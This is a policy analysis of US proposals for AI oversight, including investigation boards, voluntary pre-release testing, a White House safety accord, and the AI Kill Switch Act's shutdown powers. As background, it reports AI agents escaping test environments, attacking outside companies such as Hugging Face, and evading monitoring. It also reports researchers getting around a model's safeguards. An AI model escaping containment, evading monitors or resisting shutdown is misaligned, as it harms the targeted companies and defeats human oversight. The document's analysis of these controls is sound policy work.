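Critics thought these reports were too mild. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, the security executive Tarah Wheeler said the board had produced simple, consensus-based findings, which she compared to a crash inquiry concluding that the pilot had flown into the ground. She wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators. She argued that if the NTSB were set up like the board, the head of the aviation regulator and executives from Boeing and Delta would be investigating crashes, according to the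 Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

The third report, in April 2024, was much tougher. It examined how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's cloud service and read the email of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken account of the likely cause. Microsoft admitted the mistake to the board in November 2023 but corrected its public account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

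This is good evidence that an outside investigator can improve on a company's own account, even without subpoenas. Microsoft's president later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. But Microsoft had a lot to lose by refusing to cooperate, since the government was both a victim and a major customer. An AI developer that sells little to the government might refuse.

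The board's dependence on the executive branch was a greater weakness. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the board. The board had been investigating how Chinese hackers broke into the networks of American telephone companies, and it never finished its report.

A board created by law would be harder to remove, because abolishing it would take an act of Congress. Members of Markey's proposed board would also have fixed terms, but confirmation and fixed terms do not guarantee independence. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice chairman of the NTSB, before his term ended. The NTSB continued its work without him, whereas the cyber board had no members left.

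Witnesses at the 2024 hearing disagreed about whether industry should have seats on such a board. John Miller of the trade association ITI said its members were divided. Some valued what security companies know about attacks, while others feared that a board with only a few companies on it would favour those companies over their competitors. Wheeler opposed giving subpoena power to the board as it was then set up, arguing that company members could use it against rivals and officials could use it to regulate indirectly. She supported giving that power to an independent board.

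Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it investigated. He proposed a core of full-time members, with similarly expert substitutes for anyone who had to step aside. The permanent staff Markey proposed would partly meet this need, but many experts on frontier models work for the companies that the board would investigate. Conflicts of interest matter less for an advisory body such as the AI Risk Board in the bill published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), because it would not have to judge a particular company's failure.

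### Why the NTSB cannot ground aircraft

Markey's board would have five members, with at most three from one party, as the NTSB does. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, determine the probable cause of an accident and recommend changes. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator within the Transportation Department.

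On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 soon after takeoff. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day while the NTSB looked for the cause. On 24 January the FAA approved an inspection procedure that let the aircraft fly again. The NTSB's preliminary report, published on 6 February, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. The NTSB did not determine the probable cause until June 2025.

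The regulator therefore imposed and lifted the grounding before the investigators had published anything. Someone who has to stop a danger must act on incomplete evidence, while an investigator needs time to test explanations. An official who does both jobs may also be reluctant to admit that the emergency order was based on a mistake.

Separating investigation from enforcement also makes people more willing to talk. An engineer who left a test machine connected to the internet has good reason to stay silent if the investigator could fine the employer or suspend the model. The engineer may be more open with an investigator who only wants to know why the mistake was easy to make. Federal law supports this by keeping NTSB accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

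The protection is imperfect. Two months after the panel blew out, the NTSB's chair told senators that Boeing had still not named the workers on the team that handled such panels. Boeing sent the names that day. The chair then promised to protect the workers' identities because she feared that attention to individuals would discourage others from speaking. Subpoenas could have forced Boeing to produce the names, but the board would still have depended on the workers to volunteer what they knew.

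Miller wanted stronger protection for companies and asked Congress to make all material the cyber board obtained exempt from public-records requests, lawsuits and regulatory action. Congress would need to word such an exemption carefully. If it covered the underlying facts, a developer could hand its logs to the board and then argue that no court or regulator could use them. An exemption for only the board's copy would let victims obtain the same logs from the company.

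When the NTSB opened in 1967, it relied on the regulator, the Transportation Department, for money and administrative support. Congress made the board independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. Herr pointed out at the 2024 hearing that aviation took about 50 years to get from its first investigating body to the present NTSB, with long fights over its size and independence.

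### Recommendations without a regulator

The NTSB can work without enforcement powers because the FAA has them. When the board sends the Transportation Secretary a safety recommendation, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. The FAA refuses or delays some recommendations, but airlines and manufacturers know that it could turn a recommendation into an order.

An AI board would have no such partner today. Suppose Markey's investigators discover, two weeks into a review, that a developer is still running agents on the same kind of machine that earlier agents escaped from. The investigators could issue an urgent warning and publish what they know. If the developer disagreed, no federal agency would have a general power to make it stop, so people at risk from another escape might have only the warning to protect them.

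Publishing a board's findings can still lead companies to act. Microsoft promised to carry out the cyber board's recommendations although no regulator had ordered it to. Other developers could also use a report to fix their own test environments, and customers could ask about the failings it described. These pressures are weakest when a developer uses a model only internally, because there are no customers who could stop buying it.

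A board could also help settle the dispute over whether existing law is enough. White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members of the House subcommittee that met on 2 December indicated that it may be, and Johnson reported that Republicans complained that the government does not enforce it. By examining gaps in federal oversight after each incident, a board could show whether an agency failed to use a power it had or had no such power. Markey's bill includes this review of gaps, which makes the bill look like groundwork for stronger law.

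Congressional committees could use subpoenas to gather some of this evidence themselves, but they have few people who can interpret an agent's logs, and their priorities change with the majority. The AI safety caucus that House members announced in November plans to convene developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after incidents, Smalley reports, but a caucus cannot compel any of them to attend.

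Other bills would supply the missing power. The published draft of one, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require companies to preserve model weights and telemetry (automatic records of a system's activity), according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. This evidence would help a board even if no official ordered a shutdown, because companies have often changed or retired the model by the time investigators arrive.

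The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to halt a model, and Markey's board is supposed to coordinate with the Secretary. If Congress passed both bills, an engineer speaking to the board might reasonably worry that the Secretary would hear about it. Congress could reduce that worry by letting the board send the Secretary urgent safety findings while keeping its interview records confidential.

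## Testing before release: a blocked bill and a voluntary accord

An investigation board would start work only after an AI system had caused or nearly caused harm. Testing a model before release can catch some dangers earlier, and in 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration set up a system for such testing without a new law. Companies take part voluntarily, and the government has largely kept the terms secret. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies also signed a safety accord at the White House. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release.

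### What the 2025 Action Plan asked of agencies

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies for federal agencies. Much of it aimed to speed up AI development, but a few items resemble work the planning bills would require. CAISI would work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and nuclear weapons. It would also look for security weaknesses in models from rival countries. Agencies would recruit AI researchers and update the tests as models improved.

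The plan called for NIST to work with industry to prepare the teams that respond to cyberattacks for incidents involving AI systems. CISA would revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, and an agency's security chief would have to consult its chief AI officer. The defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies would encourage organisations to share information about AI weaknesses.

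The administration could do all this without Congress because none of it placed a duty on private companies. A federal agency whose own AI system leaked files would have a procedure to follow. The revised playbooks would not have covered Hugging Face, which is a private company, or specified whom OpenAI should call.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI could already test models with their developers' consent. In August 2024, under President Biden, its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called this a shift from a hands-off policy, and reported that the new agreements were based on the Biden-era ones, which officials had renegotiated. CAISI leads the evaluations,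 according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

A developer that cooperates can explain its model to the testers and fix a weakness before customers see it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. But because testing is voluntary, a developer can also withhold a model it expects to do badly, or not take part. Meta, whose model later broke into another company's systems during a test, was not among the three companies in the May announcement.

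### The June order and the unpublished framework

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on federal testing in front of technology executives on 21 May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he cancelled the event because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, adds that White House officials and industry had worried about the draft's effect on innovation. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony.

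The order made testing before release an official programme but kept it voluntary. CGTN (2026) reported that the order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in which companies and infrastructure operators could help find and fix software weaknesses. Officials had until 1 August to write a framework for the tests. They finished on time, according to Semafor, and briefed companies on 4 August.

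The White House did not publish the framework, so companies that had not attended the briefing had to decide whether to join a programme without seeing its terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Some of the framework's terms have come out, though the source is weak. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that companies can submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly also has rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, dishonest insiders and protecting the companies' intellectual property. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, so a small developer that has not seen the threshold would have to ask the government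 whether its new model is covered.

If Goryachev is right, the testers can expect at most 30 days under the framework. Warner's S. 5061 sets a minimum of 21 days. A company planning to release a model on 1 March 2027 would have to provide access by 8 February under Warner's bill. Under the framework, it could submit the model on 30 January, which would give the testers longer than Warner's bill guarantees. It could also submit the model on 26 February, which would leave them three days, or not submit it at all.

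### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The government has also used compulsion. Fortune reported that in June 2026 the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company could offer them again.

Export controls limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those who live in the United States. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can't easily tell which customers are foreign. That is probably why a limit on exports removed the models from the American market too.

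The power is still much narrower than general halt authority. It controls who may receive a model, so Anthropic could presumably have kept running both models for its American staff. It would have been poorly suited to stopping OpenAI's agents in July, which were attacking other companies from within OpenAI's own tests. But a developer thinking of refusing a federal test now has to consider what happened to Anthropic, so the testing programme is less voluntary in practice than on paper. Without published criteria, the developer also cannot know which findings might lead to the same treatment.

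### The accord of 29 September

The title of the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* uses the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Its signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Trump published the document, which has one page of text and one page of signatures.

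According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
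3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer addresses a failure at OpenAI, where a team saw warning signs in late May that the company's leaders did not understand. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors might have asked harder questions if they had received those warnings themselves.

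The accord also covers models in training, which Warner's condition on release would not cover. But none of the four layers gives government testers access to a model or requires a company to tell the government about an incident. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will largely decide what counts as a good control.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission might still be able to act, because it can sue companies that deceive customers and has used that power against firms that broke their published privacy promises. The commission would have to show that a company had misled its customers about something that mattered to them, which would be difficult if the broken promise concerned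 a test that no customer knew about.

The signatories and the administration disagreed about what should come next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text partly supports both men, since it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense but sets no date or test for doing so.

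### The AI Safety Board bill

Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wanted a law immediately. Their bill would create an AI Safety Board and give the federal government access to new models 45 days before release, more than twice the period in Warner's S. 5061.

The longer period would help most with dangers that take time to find. Testers can measure in a few days how well a model answers questions about weapons. They need longer to retrain a copy without its safeguards, or to watch how its agents behave over long tasks. Developers would object that 45 days is a long time when a competitor may release several models in two months.

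After its 45 days of access, a board could stop a release only if the law also let it refuse or suspend one. Otherwise, as under S. 5061, a developer could wait out the 45 days and then launch a model that had failed every test.

Cruz blocked the bill on 29 September by objecting to it on the Senate floor. A single objection was enough, so the episode does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Its supporters can still seek a committee vote, but Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which would normally handle a bill of this kind. His own talks on a broader AI bill, which Stan had described as imposing a duty of care on AI companies, had also stalled.

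Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill. Belmore reported that two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and IRS customer service, passed the Senate at about the same time. Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that Congress needed to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump was also planning a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.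 The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Trump did not explain what powers the task force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. A president can bring officials together but cannot give them authority over companies unless a statute provides it. But the members bring the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson's commission can sue companies, and Michael's department is a large customer of several developers.

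The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and its aims reportedly include preventing excessive regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It must also reconcile what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported on 15 October that the task force had adopted its charter. Whether the 120 days run from the announcement or from the charter, the deadline falls in the first half of February 2027, after the present Congress has ended.

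Its demand for incident reports followed the visa applications by Anthropic's model and came with a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The demand resembles the reporting duty in Moran's bill but lacks the bill's list of reportable events, its fines and its limits on how agencies can use a report. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to report as little as possible.

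Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, is more hopeful. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety, security and public trust will require companies to work with the government and others.

### Two letters to the task force's chair

Two senators have tried to influence the task force by letter. Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. Their first letter, released on 13 October, went to Clayton and to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which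 OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. Companies have described only a handful of break-ins in detail.

The senators asked for faster work on safety standards. They also wanted CAISI, the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified private testers to supplement them. Testers who work for neither the developer nor its paid auditor would fill a gap in the accord. But the letter could not stop developers from refusing to provide a model.

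The second letter, dated 17 November, was about defence against attacks. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that the senators wanted security standards for AI agents and a meeting of developers, infrastructure operators and agencies. They also wanted CISA to speed up the adoption by banks, hospitals and utilities of AI tools that find and repair weaknesses and block attacks. The senators wrote that AI now finds weaknesses faster than many organisations can respond, and that installing a repair can take weeks or months.

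Clayton had not commented on the letter by the next day. But he had blamed a recent series of failures at banks, airlines and technology companies on hurried repairs of weaknesses that defenders had found with AI. His explanation suggests a limit to the clearinghouse in the June order, because finding more weaknesses helps only if the owners of the affected systems can repair them without breaking something else.

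### H.R. 9363: the testing centre in law

Representative Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make federal testing permanent but keep it voluntary. It would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST to evaluate AI risks to national and economic security. The centre would work with companies by agreement and support voluntary standards. The bill would prohibit the centre from making or enforcing rules, according to the House Science Committee.

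The committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026, in the same session as Ross's. According to the House Science Committee Democrats, members adopted Obernolte's substitute text by voice vote, along with amendments from Democrats Bill Foster, Valerie Foushee and George Whitesides. Members withdrew four other amendments, including two of Obernolte's. Like Ross's bill, H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by mid-September.

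The ban on regulation is surprising because Obernolte's June draft with Lori Trahan, proposed a few weeks earlier, would have moved CAISI out of NIST and let it license auditors. Committee jurisdiction probably explains much of the difference. The Science Committee oversees NIST, while a bill that regulates companies also falls under the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte could therefore get a modest testing bill through one committee while he negotiated a stricter one in another.

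One argument for the ban is that a developer may be franker with a testing centre that cannot punish it, as witnesses may be with the NTSB for the same reason. But H.R. 9363 creates no regulator equivalent to the FAA, so a developer could release a model even after the centre had found it dangerous.

### What a statute would add

The voluntary system's main advantage is speed. Officials wrote the testing framework in 60 days, while Ross has been trying to pass a reporting bill since September 2024. Officials can also change a test as soon as a new kind of model appears, without asking Congress. A statute could offer four other advantages.

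The most immediate of these is money, which the accord does not give the government. H.R. 9363 would authorise at least twice CAISI's 2026 budget each year, although Congress would still have to appropriate it. Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration to make sure CAISI had enough funding, but Congress controls the budget.

A statute would also last longer. Biden's 2023 order used a Cold War law on defence production to require developers to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The testing centre has had three names since 2023. Biden's officials founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) then announced that Trump had ordered agencies to adopt his preferred term, after which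 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A later president could rename it again or close it. Under H.R. 9363, closing it would take an act of Congress, although Congress could still withhold its funding.

Warner's S. 5061 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would impose daily fines on a company that withheld a model, but H.R. 9363 would not, so a developer could ignore the centre as easily as it can break the accord. The export controls on Anthropic's models probably hurt the company more than Warner's minimum fine would have. But a company can know in advance what a statutory fine would be and challenge it in court, and a president has less freedom to apply it only to companies he dislikes. Sacks and other officials had been openly hostile to Anthropic for some time, which makes it harder to tell whether the government would have treated another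 developer's models the same way.

The terms of a statute are public, so a new company can learn its duties without an invitation to the White House. Test results may still be secret, as they would be under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has shown that officials can publish some results without a developer's consent. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026 and found that all four provided plans for terrorist attacks, Greig and Smalley report. Its investigators could run these tests because the products were already on sale. To find the same fault before release, they would have needed the developers' permission or a law that gave them access.

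## What a shutdown power would add: the AI Kill Switch Act beside the planning bills

A law that gave testers access to every new model would still leave the developer to decide what to do about a bad result. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down its model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. An order would have no time limit, and defying one could cost a company up to $20 million a day. But the bill's definitions leave out some dangerous situations, and may leave out the Hugging Face attack.

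### Which companies and models it covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. That is close to the threshold of 10^26 operations in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. Ten thousand chips could perform that many operations in 116 days, which would cost about $84 million at a rent of $3 an hour per chip. But computing gets cheaper, and if the rent halved, the bill's threshold measured in operations would double without any change to the law.

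The bill covers a company if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and took in at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. It isn't clear whether these tests apply to each model separately. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) assumes they do. On that reading, a model that went on sale in March would have earned nothing the year before, so the bill could not apply to it until the following January. The bill would never apply to a model the company never offered to others.

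The text also supports a broader reading. It defines a covered system only by computing power and puts the sales and revenue tests in the definition of a covered company. A company that qualified through one product might therefore be covered for all its large models, including internal ones. CISA, which would run the programme, could settle the question when it updated both definitions by rule. It would have 90 days to do so and would revisit them every year.

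On either reading, the revenue test leaves out a well-funded laboratory that has trained a very capable model but has not yet sold much. Open models are another gap. Lieu argued for quick passage in an interview that his office published as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), and there he spoke of "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private.

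### A working off switch

CISA would have 90 days to write a rule requiring covered companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as reducing the model's computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

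If a company stops a model on the servers that run it, the model's agents usually stop too, even those working inside another firm's network, because each decision they make comes from those servers. However, any program an agent has already planted in the network could keep running.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate over off switches misses the point. According to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, he would rather see compulsory monitoring, because models cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown. The July attack partly supports his view, since OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing but could stop them once it did. His objection is weaker against the rest of the bill, because a company may be able to switch off a model and still refuse to.

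Two other proposals address technical controls. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their systems, but the Senate blocked it in September, Giella reports. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, would have NIST write standards for tracing agents to their builders, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Tracing might have shortened the nine days between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. But NIST's standards would presumably be voluntary, and they would have helped only if OpenAI had applied them to agents it never expected to leave a test.

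### What it shares with the reporting bills

A covered company would have to report an incident to Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The department could subpoena witnesses and documents, and companies' submissions would be exempt from public-records laws. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day. Without its emergency section, the bill would look much like Moran's own reporting bill.

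Moran's reporting bill would bar agencies from using a report to take enforcement action against the company that filed it, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act a report could lead straight to a shutdown order. Officials need some link between reports and orders to act on what they learn. But that link gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to conclude that an event was not a reportable incident, and the definitions would leave them plenty of room to argue it.

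### When Homeland Security could give an order

The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director, would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could then give an order after determining that one of four things had happened:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
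- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Only the second item requires harm. The fourth is so broad that it might cover a shopping agent that was told to find a good laptop and chose the cheapest one. Homeland Security could not lawfully shut down a model over that, because an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu describes the design as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill's text is looser, because a shutdown could be proportionate to a serious incident even if a milder order would also have worked.

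The bill is much stricter about timing, because the incident must already have occurred. If a laboratory test showed that a model could take over a power grid, Homeland Security could not order its developer to do anything. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk". A credible risk is not enough under the bill's text, although CISA would have to consider it when deciding what kind of off switch to require.

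This also weakens the sponsors' favourite argument. Lieu points to June 2026, when the government used export controls, which he calls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", against two Anthropic models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls were meant for foreigners but also cut off American users until the Commerce Department lifted them later that month.

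Lieu is right that export controls were a clumsy way to deal with a weak safeguard. But nothing in Anthropic's account would qualify as an incident under his bill, because human researchers got around the safeguards, nobody died, and the model concealed nothing. The sponsors nevertheless promise in their announcement to deal with deployed models that have "insufficient guardrails". If the same thing happened after the bill became law, the government would probably have to use export controls again.

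### What happens after an order

A company that received an order would have to carry it out itself, because the government could not shut the model down directly. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

The $20 million fine would apply to a company that disobeyed, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to force the company to comply. Under one clause, a violation that results from a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. As written, the clause might excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency, although the sponsors presumably had minor lapses in mind.

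The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order, no test for lifting it and no duty to review it. Appeals often take months, and a model can become obsolete in that time, so an order could end a product's commercial life before a court ruled. The FRONTIER Act is much better on this point because its orders lapse after 45 or 90 days, and each must state what would end it. The Commerce Secretary would have to rescind an order once those conditions were met, and answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. The Secretary would also have to justify the order at a hearing, according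 to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

A shutdown would also affect users who had done nothing wrong, such as a hospital that used the model to schedule operations. The bill directs CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule on off switches, but the emergency section does not repeat that instruction. Foreign customers may worry too, and the bill's name will not reassure them. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. Published triggers and a right of appeal might still reassure foreign governments more than sudden export controls do.

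The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. He cites a poll that, as his office describes it, found 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. The poll does not show how many voters would trust Homeland Security to decide when companies must shut them down.

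### The bills side by side

The table compares the main measures of this Congress, starting with those that impose no requirements on private developers. It omits the most restrictive, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The last column gives the furthest stage each measure was known to have reached by 5 December 2026. Congress.gov, the official record, may show later action.

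| Measure | Agency | Compulsory for developers? | Trigger and deadline | What the government learns | What it may order | Penalty | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (Ross) | NIST | No | Someone finds a flaw; no deadline | Whatever people choose to report | Nothing | None | Approved in House committee, June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | NIST | No | Agreement with a developer; no deadline | Test results | Nothing | None | Approved in House committee, June 2026 |
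| Stop Rogue AI Act (Lawler, Gottheimer) | NIST | Presumably not | None reported | How to trace and monitor agents | Nothing reported | None reported | Introduced |
| AI Security Playbook (LaHood) | NSA | No | Final report after 270 days | Developers' weak points | Nothing | None | Shorter version became law, December 2025 |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Homeland Security | No | Yearly, for five years | Terrorists' use of AI | Nothing | None | Passed House, November 2025 |
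| Public health strategy (Budd, Markey) | Health and Human Services | No | One strategy | Health threats from misuse | Nothing | None | In Senate committee since February 2025 |
| Defence incident programme (H.R. 8800) | Defense | Only as suppliers, if at all | Failure or near miss; "prompt" report | Failures of the department's own AI | Limits on its own use | None in the draft | Bill passed House, July 2026 |
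| Board of Investigations Act (Markey) | New board | Yes, by subpoena | Hack or near miss; no deadline reported | Causes and gaps in oversight | Evidence only | None reported | Introduced, September 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | NSA | Yes | Release; access 21 days before | The model and its weights | Nothing on safety grounds | At least $100,000 a day | In Senate committee since July 2026 |
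| AI Safety Board bill (Warner, Schatz) | New board | Yes | Release; access 45 days before | The model | Not reported | Not reported | Blocked on Senate floor, September 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy | Yes | Training or release; material on request | Code, weights, training data, test results | Nothing after a bad test | At least $1 million a day | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
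| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Commerce | Yes | Incident, near miss or dangerous capability; 7 days | What happened and why, if known | Corrections to reporting | Up to $2 million a day | In House committee since June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Yes | Incident; 15 days | Incidents and audits | No suspension | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Commerce | Yes | Incident; 72 hours | Incidents, audits, internal risks | Suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an order | In House committee since July 2026 |
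| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Not announced | Yes | Incident; deadline not announced | Incidents and safety frameworks | Emergency stop | Civil fines, amount not announced | Outline, November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Homeland Security | Yes | Incident outside testing; 15 days | Incidents; evidence kept after an order | Slowdown, restriction or shutdown | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | In House committee since July 2026 |

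Every measure that has won a committee or floor vote is voluntary for private developers, except perhaps when they sell to the military. Only the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act outline and the AI Kill Switch Act include a power to stop a dangerous model, and none of them has won such a vote. The other compulsory bills mostly punish companies for withholding things such as reports or access to a model, not for running a dangerous one.

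Most of the bills also depend on the developer to notice a problem. The exceptions are the testing programmes, the FRONTIER Act's auditors and Markey's board, which would let outsiders find problems themselves.

The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act before an incident, but only to prevent mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could respond to much less serious incidents, but only after they had happened outside testing. Even if Congress passed both bills, neither department could stop the release of a new model that a test had shown was likely to cause $500 million in damage.

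Passing both bills would also create a conflict, because the FRONTIER Act lets only Commerce restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that an order from Homeland Security was based on such a risk and therefore exceeded the department's authority. Homeland Security would reply that it was responding to an incident that had already happened. Congress could avoid a lawsuit by specifying which department acts in which case.

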